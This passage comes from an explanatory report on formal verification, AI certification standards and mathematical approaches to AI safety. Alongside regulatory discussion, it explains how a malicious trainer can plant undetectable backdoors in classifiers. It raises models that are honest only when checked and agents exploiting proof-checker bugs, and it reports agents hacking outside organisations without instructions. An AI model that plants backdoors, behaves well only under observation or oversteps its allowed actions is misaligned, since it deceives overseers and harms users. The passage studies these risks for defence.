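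The second example was checked in Lean. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal down to machine instructions. It puts the proof at over three million lines, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. Security proofs on paper usually cover only a protocol's design, so they miss errors that programmers introduce when implementing it. This proof also covers the implementation. However, according to EconoTimes, the verified program was a harness, a small program built around Signal's code for one-to-one sessions and messages, and did not include the whole library.

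Both teams had the resources of a leading AI company. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with consumer subscriptions built a set of verified layers in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Earlier projects of this kind took expert teams years. The author is a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that others could repeat the result, so it is weak evidence about what an ordinary programmer could do, but much better evidence that writing proofs no longer takes a large team.

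### Whether the right statement was proved

As proofs become easier to produce, checking what they prove becomes more important. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent for a verified sorting program, and the agent proves that the output is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies this specification, so the proof assistant will accept the proof. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Experienced programmers know this example, but a missing condition in a specification for an inference server may be much harder to notice.

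An announcement can also be broader than the theorem behind it. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a joint project to verify in Lean the correctness of all the core "chips" in SP1 Hypercube, which are components of a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation site, concludes that the work established strong security properties for certain parts. It also had known limits, and reviewers later found previously unknown gaps. The proofs covered less than a reader of the announcement would have assumed, though they had not failed.

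*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* makes the most ambitious case for proving everything anyway. For sixty years people have regarded verification as an extra burden, but AI now produces code faster than anyone can review it, so the code is usable only if machines check it. ARIA's call makes the same point, that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" (quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*).

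Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept most of this but argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and models. Their example is an Anthropic developer who asked a model to formalise a software package in Lean and got 16 sets of corrections for real bugs. They consider formalising code an excellent way to find bugs because it forces both people and models to make their assumptions explicit. The exercise does not show that the corrected code is right, since the model chose what to formalise. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company that sells expertise in specifications, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the argument holds regardless.

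In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but objects to the phrase "formally verified software". A bug report is easy to check, because anyone can run the program and watch it fail. To check a verified program, someone has to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof assistant, and a mistake in any of them can undermine a claim meant to hold for every input. Proving facts about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but not the need to trust the descriptions of the processor and the operating system.

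Keles argues that readers could trust the experts who spent years on CompCert or seL4 not to have proved something trivial, and that other researchers reviewed and built on the work. Both systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software about a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine. He wants developers to state which properties they proved and what they had to assume.

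This objection is strongest against claims that a whole program is correct, and much weaker against claims that it will not crash or that it enforces a limit on uploads. Those claims are short enough for people to read, and testing that the software does its job makes it hard for a useless program to pass. Developers can check longer specifications by deliberately breaking the program. If they remove the code that separates two customers' data and the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require that separation.

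Proof assistants need checking too, because an AI agent that searches hard enough for a proof could find an error in the kernel and use it to prove something false. Keles notes that people already discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate them. Such tools can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone supplied, but not that the statement describes what the software's users need.

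## How proofs count in certification and law

A verifier's output alone cannot establish whether a product is safe enough for its intended use, which is what a regulator or customer wants to know. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts as claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is a record, such as a test result, that establishes facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by dividing the claim into smaller ones. The paper lists formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence; others include experiments, expert opinion and data from the field.

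### From a proved property to a claim about a product

Suppose a company sells a monitor that tells factories when to replace the bearings in their pumps. A neural network estimates each bearing's remaining life from sensor readings. The company took 1,000 readings with accurate laboratory instruments, and a verifier proved a robustness property around each one. The company wants to claim that bearings rarely fail in use if crews follow the monitor's advice. Its argument might look like this:

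| Sub-claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Around each of the 1,000 readings, sensor errors of up to 1% change the estimate by at most 10 hours | Proof |
| The monitor's software gives the same estimates as the network in the proof | Proof or tests |
| Sensors in factories are accurate to within 1% | Data from calibration |
| The 1,000 readings are typical of pumps in use | Data from factories, and judgement about which conditions matter |
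| With accurate readings, the estimate is at most 50 hours too high | Data from bearings run until they failed |
| Crews replace a bearing when its estimate falls to 100 hours | Data from maintenance records |
| A margin of 40 hours makes the risk of failure acceptable | Judgement |

The two errors add up to at most 60 hours, so a bearing estimated to have 100 hours left should have at least 40. The proof contributes one number to this calculation. If the sensors' error grows to 2 per cent as they age, the proof is still valid but no longer supports the claim.

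The fourth row is necessary because the proof covers only small neighbourhoods of 1,000 readings. If those readings are a random sample of factory conditions, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the same property holds around at least 99.7 per cent of the readings pumps produce in use. A verifier suits this calculation because its verdict on each trial is reliable. The limit of 50 hours also comes from a sample, so in rare cases a bearing may exceed it.

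A safety case for a pump monitor can remain valid for years if the company leaves its neural network unchanged. Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases are poorly suited to generative AI. Developers discover many of its capabilities only after training and often have no agreed right answers to test against, so they may be able to argue only that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. A supplier may also update a language model without the consent of the company that built a product on it, which especially undermines a proof about the model's weights.

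### The Collins study and EASA's guidance

Developers of ordinary aircraft software trace their code back to requirements and measure how much of it their tests run. Code coverage is useless for neural networks, as explained earlier. Cofer points out that tracing fails too, because a weight does not correspond to any requirement. Developers therefore need another way to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour.

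In a joint study published in April 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), Collins and the European regulator EASA examined whether formal methods could help, using the Collins estimator of bearing life described earlier. According to EASA, the study used formal and statistical methods to assess the quality of the data and to check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The related paper, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describes a procedure that bounds the network's outputs and then uses simulation to search for counterexamples.

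EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet several key certification objectives, but that the tools had to be able to handle larger networks. Collins had a commercial interest in the first conclusion. Cofer's slides say the company's goals included getting EASA to validate formal methods as a way to comply and positioning itself as a technical leader. Scale is no longer an obstacle for this network, since the best verifiers settled every property of it in the 2026 competition.

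The study also concerned a fairly undemanding use. Crews use the estimates on the ground, and *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) notes that airlines can count health monitoring towards required maintenance only for tasks that do not affect safety. The study is good evidence that a regulator takes such proofs seriously, but not that a regulator would rely on one where lives depend on the network.

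EASA set objectives for machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Under these objectives, developers should verify that a trained model is stable throughout its operational design domain (the full range of conditions in which it is meant to work) and robust in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but "limited to local evaluations". Such proofs cover only the area around individual test points, so developers need other evidence for most of the domain.

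Another objective is a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate in training and its error rate in use. The paper gives a classic bound from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong, and d measures how flexible the family of models is. If d is 1 million and δ is 5 per cent, limiting the gap to one percentage point takes about 124 billion examples. EASA therefore considers such bounds too loose for large networks at present. It allows developers to use a large separate test set instead, for which the network's size does not matter. The 2024 paper also rules out systems that keep learning in service, so the weights in the aircraft can stay the same as those in the proof.

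The more harm a failure could do, the more evidence a developer needs. Cofer proposes that black-box testing should be nearly enough when the consequences are minor. Simple networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could qualify even for the most critical functions, but only with a full development process and a justification that they have no unintended behaviour. That justification could be a formal proof, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing.

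The industry standard that would set out such a process is unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to prepare it as ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that August. The committee's presentation that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

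### ISO/IEC 24029-2

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. These methods include solvers, abstract interpretation and reachability analysis. The possible results are the same three that a verifier gives.

A shared method makes two companies' results easier to compare, but one company's requirements may still be stricter than the other's. Both could follow the method correctly even if one proved robustness for changes of 0.001 and the other for changes of 0.1.

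Definitions in standards can also cause trouble. A draft of the next part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, defines stability as producing the same output when the input changes in specified ways. That suits a classifier, but an estimate of bearing life will usually change slightly when a sensor reading does. Read literally, the definition would make the pump monitor unstable even though its estimate never changes by more than 10 hours.

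*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego et al., 2025) reports that ISO/IEC 24029 and two related documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. But IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks in safety systems. An engineer at a chemical plant could therefore produce a proof by following ISO/IEC 24029 and find that IEC 61511 has no provision for it.

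### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. The Act states its accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, so regulators and auditors have to turn them into criteria that a company can test. A proof of local robustness could support a claim that a system is robust, but not that it is accurate.

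In aviation, EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build them into the rules for each area of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on operations with no person present. The consultation closed on 12 August.

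EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. For example, a software tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. Machine-checked proofs written by AI fit this principle well, provided someone also checks the statements they prove.

The California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, the most capable general AI models, rely mainly on published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, not mathematical proofs. A developer can publish a framework or report an incident without proving anything about a model. This is understandable, because few requirements on language models can be stated formally.

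Proofs could still make such frameworks easier to enforce. If a developer promises an upload limit like the one described earlier, an auditor could rerun the proof, then inspect the servers to confirm they run the verified software. The auditor would still depend on records and interviews to check a promise to train staff or respond quickly to incidents.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives two reasons why formal verification has not advanced certification further, and proposes statistical certification instead. The first is that verification is NP-complete, which the paper takes to rule out networks with more than a few thousand neurons. This is too pessimistic, because verifiers have settled some properties of far larger networks. The second, stronger reason is that a verifier usually needs the network's weights, which a company may refuse to share, while a regulator can sample a system's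 answers just by running it. Sampling gives weaker guarantees against adversaries, so regulators of critical systems have good reason to ask for the weights.

### Joining machine learning to safety engineering

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that using learned components safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline. Machine-learning researchers usually start with existing data, whereas safety engineers would first specify what data the task requires, including rare conditions, and then collect it. The report also proposes public test sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm each could cause. Researchers would then train systems to keep risk (probability times harm) below a set limit even if some scenarios became more common. Such a limit would still hold for the driving network described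 earlier if a customer used it on a foggier coast.

The report describes formal verification as useful but far from sufficient. Based on competition results up to 2023, it describes the methods as "orders of magnitude behind" the best vision models. Verifiers have improved since then, but even the winner of the 2026 competition left more than a third of the properties of some small vision transformers unsettled. According to the report, existing methods also cannot feasibly be scaled far enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for large general-purpose models.

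Even much faster verifiers would not solve the problem of weather, which does more than change each pixel slightly. The report suggests training a generative model to imitate changes such as snowfall. Such a model might take a clear photograph and two numbers, for the amount and direction of snow, and produce a snowy version. A verifier could then prove a property for every allowed value of those numbers. The proof would cover only the kinds of snow that the model can produce, so engineers would still have to compare its images with real photographs.

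The report finds an even larger gap in methods for evaluating complete systems in the settings where people use them. Researchers have concentrated on whether a component performs well in expected conditions and largely neglected how a system recovers from unexpected ones. A proof about a component does not establish how the complete system will perform in use.

### Whether certificates breed false confidence

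EASA warns that people may rely too much on the outputs of AI systems, and a certificate could make this worse. A customer who reads "proved robust" may not ask which inputs the proof covers.

The phrase "100% correct" can be accurate and still mislead. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies collision-avoidance systems in which a small neural network replaces most of a large table of advice. The developers run the network on every entry in the table and store the entries it gets wrong in a smaller table, which the system consults first. With the best designs, the network gets at least 97 per cent of the entries right, and the smaller table corrects the rest. The system is then "100% correct" at every point on the table's grid, but that description does not cover situations between those points.

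Real aircraft are usually between those points, and this check doesn't cover them there unless the system first rounds its inputs to the grid. An earlier version used verifiers to cover the spaces in between, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach, and even that took 304,000 separate regions. "Correct" also means only that the system agrees with the original table, so any bad advice in the table would remain.

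If a regulator issued certificates for robustness alone, it could reward companies for selling less accurate classifiers, because certified training usually reduces accuracy. Also requiring a minimum accuracy would reduce this incentive.

Attempting a proof can also show that confidence in a product is unjustified. Cofer describes how researchers used Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Boeing could then correct the network or restrict its use before certification.

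Developers can also describe their results precisely. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* lists four properties that someone could prove about its estimator and the conditions each requires. It states that nobody ran a solver, so none of the four counts as proved, and it makes no claim of certification. Calling the estimator "formally verifiable" without this explanation could have led readers to assume that someone had verified it.

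The objection is therefore strong against a simple badge but weaker against a safety case that lists its assumptions, because other people can check those assumptions. In the pump example, the certificate could require a calibration every six months and lapse if any sensor's error exceeded 1 per cent. It is still largely unknown whether such arrangements prevent accidents. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* and found that limited real-world validation was a persistent gap.

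## What mathematicians, theorists and engineers each contribute

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal. He took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and in September announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) as its scientific director. His reason, given in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, is that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence" and that mathematicians are comfortable with problems whose answers nobody knows.

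MAISI has an initial US$10 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the engineers and researchers who develop the most advanced models. Its first full research semester starts in January 2027, so it has no results yet.

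### Why testing may not be enough

A civil engineer who has tested a beam under 10 and 20 tonnes can predict how it will behave under 15, because a theory of how steel bends connects the three cases. Nobody has such a theory for neural networks, which can classify two photographs correctly and misclassify a third that looks halfway between them. Sampling limits such as 3/n apply only to inputs from the same source as the test sample, and random generation and gradient search cover only inputs from a set that somebody defined.

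Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, a November essay for TIME, calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundation in a "precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". Tsimerman's own question is how to extract what a network has learned from the "pile of numbers" inside it. *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's page for a research programme in late 2025, similarly says that the dangers of adopting neural networks quickly are difficult to assess because people understand little of what they do and how they learn.

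Other mathematicians have called for the profession to get involved. In October 2026, 32 of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between these sectors, guided by the mathematics community, to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety. Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026) go further in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* and want mathematical verification to become a national mission.

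Most of these recommendations for mathematics come from mathematicians, so their agreement is weak evidence. The historical argument is also mixed. The University of Oxford points out that public-key cryptography and modern control theory began as mathematical insights and later became essential to industry. But engineers built working steam engines long before physicists explained them, and neural networks seem closer to that case. The American Mathematical Society argued in a 2024 white paper that deeper mathematical understanding would let developers make the most effective choice first "instead of eventually by chance". Steam engines improved in this way after physicists developed a theory of heat.

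There is a real gap in understanding, but mathematicians may not be able to fill it. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, describes its theory track as a bet that experiments alone will not answer some of the hardest questions. Three lines of work give some idea of how the bet is going.

### A flaw that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on examples it held back. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether the bank could also detect a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the company change the classifier's answer whenever it likes. With such a backdoor, the company could charge applicants to tell them how to alter the last few digits of the amount they request so that the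 classifier approves the loan.

Call the original classifier h and the version with the backdoor g. Each returns 1 for "approve" or −1 for "refuse". Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, whatever h is, a malicious trainer can construct g and a secret key so that both of these statements hold:

- Anyone with the key can efficiently turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which g(x′) = −g(x).
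- Without the key, no efficient program that can only submit inputs and read the answers can find even one input x for which g(x) ≠ h(x), except with negligible probability.

The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning ones that nobody can forge in a reasonable time. Much of internet security already relies on this assumption. "Efficient" means running in polynomial time. The tester may query both classifiers and still won't find a difference. So g is practically as accurate as h on ordinary data, and the bank's accuracy check cannot expose it.

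Engineers could not have established this by experiment, because no number of failed searches shows that every future search will fail. The theorem also gives them a reason not to spend effort on cleverer tests that only query the classifier, because no such test will solve the problem unless it also breaks digital signatures.

This theorem does not cover a bank that has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate results for that case, covering two particular training methods, one of which produces networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. The malicious trainer runs the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Under other standard assumptions from cryptography and complexity theory, no efficient program can then distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training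 data.

This second kind of backdoor limits verifiers as well as tests. Suppose honest training produced a perfectly robust network, while the backdoored network had a counterexample close to every input. A sound verifier never reports the backdoored network as robust. If the verifier is also efficient, its results for the two networks can differ only very rarely, so it must almost always fail to prove the honestly trained network robust too. For such a training method, the user would need a guarantee about how the training ran, not just about the finished network.

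The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand cryptographic evidence that the company followed the procedure. This works if the company provides only computing power, but not if the bank hired it for its expertise. Training the delivered network a little further may not help, since the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, helps only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are. Goldwasser and others returned to the problem in 2025 with *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which is about removing backdoors without detecting them.

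All of this concerns a dishonest trainer. The theorem does not show that honest training ever produces flaws this well hidden. A developer who trains its own models has more reason to worry about ordinary rare failures.

### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research organisation, wants to estimate the probability of such failures from the structure of the network. It uses heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate from what is known so far and can be revised when someone notices something new.

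Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, each of which misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car hits someone only if both miss. In 100,000 trials, a tester would see about ten misses by each sensor and almost certainly none by both at once. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that both miss is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. Now suppose an engineer discovers that every miss happens in heavy rain, which falls 1 per cent of the time. Each sensor then misses one pedestrian in 100 when it rains heavily. If those misses are independent of each other, both sensors miss one pedestrian in 10,000 in heavy rain, or one in a million overall.

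A proof could not have assumed that the sensors fail independently. From the two individual failure rates alone, it could guarantee only that the rate of double failures is at most one in 10,000, since the sensors might always fail together. Compact proofs had the same problem when they had to assume the worst possible combination of errors from simplifying a model. A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to, which Christiano and colleagues called the presumption of independence in 2022. It gives up certainty to get an estimate closer to the truth, and it can be badly wrong if nobody has noticed a shared cause of failure, such as rain.

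Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether such reasoning helps with real but small transformers. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, each with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The input was random text from one of eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, with each token drawn independently. The task was to estimate how often the model would rank one particular token as the most likely to come next.

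To get reference probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once. The reference values are rough at the lower end, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

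Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the rare output is common, then corrects for the change. If an input has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, each occurrence of the output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a model produces the output only when a certain token appears in two positions, each with probability 1/1,000. With ordinary sampling, this happens about once in a million runs. Raising both probabilities to ½ makes it happen in a quarter of runs, and each occurrence counts as (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004. The average is 0.25 × 0.000004, or one in a million, the same as before.

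The program has to find which tokens to favour. One version used gradients to score the tokens at each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that gave the target a high score. This meant it could also detect tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values. The more complex one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the list of numbers just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then assumes the parts are independent and pairs the a from each run with the b from every run. This turns 65,536 runs into up to 4.3 billion artificial samples, enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event that never occurred in the original runs. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and if they do, the estimate is biased. The simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the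 gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Extrapolation, which relies on the presumption of independence, gave better estimates than ordinary sampling but worse ones than importance sampling, which uses a smarter search. The results were similar on the four sources that Wu and Hilton had set aside until the methods were final.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find actual inputs that cause the behaviour, and it returns zero if those inputs are too well hidden. Extrapolation needs no example, so in principle it could warn of a failure that no search has found. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability, rather than only training it on failures already found. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for at least some ways of training, no efficient method can expose every hidden failure from the weights.

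A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), criticises the scoring. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. This suits safety work, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm. But the penalty is undefined when the estimate q is zero, as it often was for several methods. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula whose constants they chose to minimize the penalty. Choosing those constants requires the true probabilities, which someone with a new model would not have. The comparison may therefore overrate methods whose raw estimates were poor but easy to correct.

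The 2026 paper proposes other scores and a new method that divides a rare event into stages. If one input in 1,000 gets past a first threshold, one in 1,000 of those gets past a second, and one in 1,000 of those produces the output, the probability is one in a billion, and each stage needs only thousands of samples. This improves search and sampling more than heuristic argument. All of these methods estimate the probability of a formally defined output on a formally defined distribution, such as a particular next token in random text. Neither harmful advice nor the distribution of real conversations is formally defined.

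### When good behaviour in training carries over

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how systems generalise from examples. Suppose a program learns from two examples, that 0 should give 0 and that 1 should give 1. The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = x² both fit these examples, but at x = 3 they give 3 and 9. Which function the program learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, meaning the preferences that the training method, the network's design and other choices build into it.

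The same thing can happen with conduct if an assistant trains only on tasks where supervisors can check its answers. "Be honest" and "be honest when someone can check" then fit every example equally well, and they lead to different behavior only after release. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, asks when models that seem well behaved in training stop behaving well in new situations, and which training choices make this more likely. It also notes that training runs with identical designs can produce qualitatively different solutions.

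The generalisation bound that EASA quotes is too loose for large networks, and it assumes that inputs in use come from the same source as the training examples. UK AISI notes that no concise theory predicts large-scale events in training, such as sudden jumps in ability, from the small updates that cause them. Researchers devise most current explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs afterwards, and those explanations could not have predicted the failures.

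Some of the open problems are precise enough that an answer would have an obvious use. One is whether anyone can put an upper limit on how fast a model loses its safety training during further training. A developer who knew that the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests could fall by at most 1 percentage point per 1,000 updates could work out how often to retest it. Another problem is whether a measure of the model's complexity, tracked during training, can predict a change in its honesty.

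Theorems also exist for some ways of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check directly. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for and against an answer, which makes it easier for a judge to decide. Some results show that a property such as honesty holds in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.001 and a system gives 10 million answers a day, 10,000 of them may be dishonest, and an attacker would try to find the questions that lead to them. UK AISI therefore asks whether developers can limit the harm a system does in those cases. The theorems also often describe an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy, so they apply only if training gets close enough to it.

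So far, this part of the theory consists mainly of well-chosen questions, which are useful but do not yet help an engineer decide whether to release a model next month.

### What engineers supply

Someone has to know what can go wrong in a hospital or an aircraft before anyone can write a theorem about it. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot that spills water, a nuisance in a laboratory but a danger in the home of someone who needs care. The same workshop warned designers to expect that users will make mistakes, try to game a system or use it for purposes it wasn't designed for. In healthcare, each new patient may differ from everyone in the training data. If a mathematician assumes cooperative users and typical patients, the resulting theorem can be correct but not apply to the system in actual use.

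Engineers also find out which difficulties matter in practice. Verification is NP-complete, but people had to build verifiers to learn how quickly a good one could settle the ACAS Xu queries. Engineers have shown, too, that correct reasoning can start from a false assumption, for instance that a disk carries out requests in order or that arithmetic is exact.

Some failures are not anticipated until they happen. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Rieger, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that internal agents had hacked outside organisations without explicit instructions to do so. A safety specification written beforehand might well have omitted this. Such incidents are a good argument for Tsimerman's view that the best place for him to work on safety is inside a machine-learning laboratory.

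Anthropic's experience suggests that engineers can make useful tools without a full theory. In December 2026 its interpretability team announced a shift from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully describing a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now monitors its products with tools based on such translations, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

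This is strong evidence that the problem is difficult, because the team had full access to the weights and good reason to succeed. It weakens the hope that mathematicians will soon be able to work out from a network's "pile of numbers" what it has learned, but it does not show that theory is useless. When a monitor translates a model's activity as "the user wants a recipe", engineers need to know how often the translation is wrong and whether it fails most when the model is concealing something. Experiments can measure the error rate on known cases, but whether errors are most common during concealment is another question about unfamiliar inputs.

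*Science of Safe AI* lists four groups whose ideas must be combined: learning theorists, formal-methods researchers, the people who build large models, and researchers who study how people interact with AI. The last group, easily overlooked in a division into mathematicians, theorists and engineers, studies which guarantees people need before they can reasonably trust a system. Workshop participants also observed that the value of safety is hard to turn into revenue, which makes safety a lower priority for industry and a good subject for publicly funded research.

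### Whether formal verification is overrated

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but in his 2024 talk he objected to particular claims about what it can do for AI safety. One objection was that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. That is still true two years later. AI that writes proofs quickly has not changed it, because the hard part is bounding what the network does rather than writing the proof.

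He also argues that treating rounded numbers as exact makes a proof's conclusions "completely irrelevant". This goes too far, since a proof with a large enough margin still holds after rounding. Engineers were right to raise the problem, which mathematicians can often fix.

Hatfield-Dodds's most important objection is to proofs that rely on a world model. He says they move the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer people to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. But moving a problem can help if other people can then work on it. Once Kaashoek and Zeldovich had written down their model of a computer, they could test it against real implementations and correct it. Nobody can yet do the same for a model of society, so Hatfield-Dodds has the better argument in that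 case.

Some advocates hope that AI will write verified tools that make general AI systems unnecessary. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the tools but doubts that they can replace general AI. Explicit software is unlikely to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems. A user could also easily turn a tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action as robot commands, running them, and repeating the process in a loop. A proof that the tool answers each question correctly would not cover the loop, just as a proof that a car always steers towards the centre of its lane did not keep it there.

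Much of the theory avoids these objections, because they concern proofs about particular systems. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, for example, applies to every classifier, whatever its size, and can be used without examining the weights.

### Whether AI provers make mathematicians unnecessary

Another doubt is whether the work needs mathematicians, even if it needs mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results on open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Be Giant's *Is this the end of math as we know it?*, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, widely regarded as the most important problem in mathematics. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe the resulting worry that human mathematicians may not be needed if AI can solve such problems.

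In July, Tsimerman doubted that the mathematics profession would survive in its present form, as Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes his fear that the field is in jeopardy. In August, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, but results that autumn made this assessment outdated.

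De Toffoli and Duede reply that a proof should give people insight they can share, and they think the AI proofs have not done this. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), expects the meaning of mathematical understanding to change, as it has before. He thinks it may take a whole community of mathematicians to interpret an AI system's output. Harvard CMSA likewise wants universities to give credit for turning a machine-checked proof into mathematics that people can read.

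For safety, the strength of this reply depends on what the proof is for. People can benefit from a program that cannot crash without understanding 600,000 lines of proof, as long as they understand the statement it proves. A theory of how networks generalise is different, because engineers would want to know why a model behaves well in order to decide what to change in its training. An AI system may be able to explain that too, and if it can, fewer people will be needed to prove theorems or teach them.

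Choosing the definitions is harder to hand over to AI. Researchers had been calling backdoors "undetectable" for years without defining the word, while rival groups kept claiming better ways to hide or find them. Goldwasser and colleagues first specified what the detector may see and how long it may run, which made it possible to prove claims about undetectability. AI can propose such definitions, and probably good ones. But a proof assistant cannot check whether a formula for "honest" matches what people mean by honesty, and it would be unwise to leave that judgement to the system whose honesty is in question. It requires someone who can read the formula and knows how people will use the system, and a good engineer may be as well placed to do this as a mathematician.
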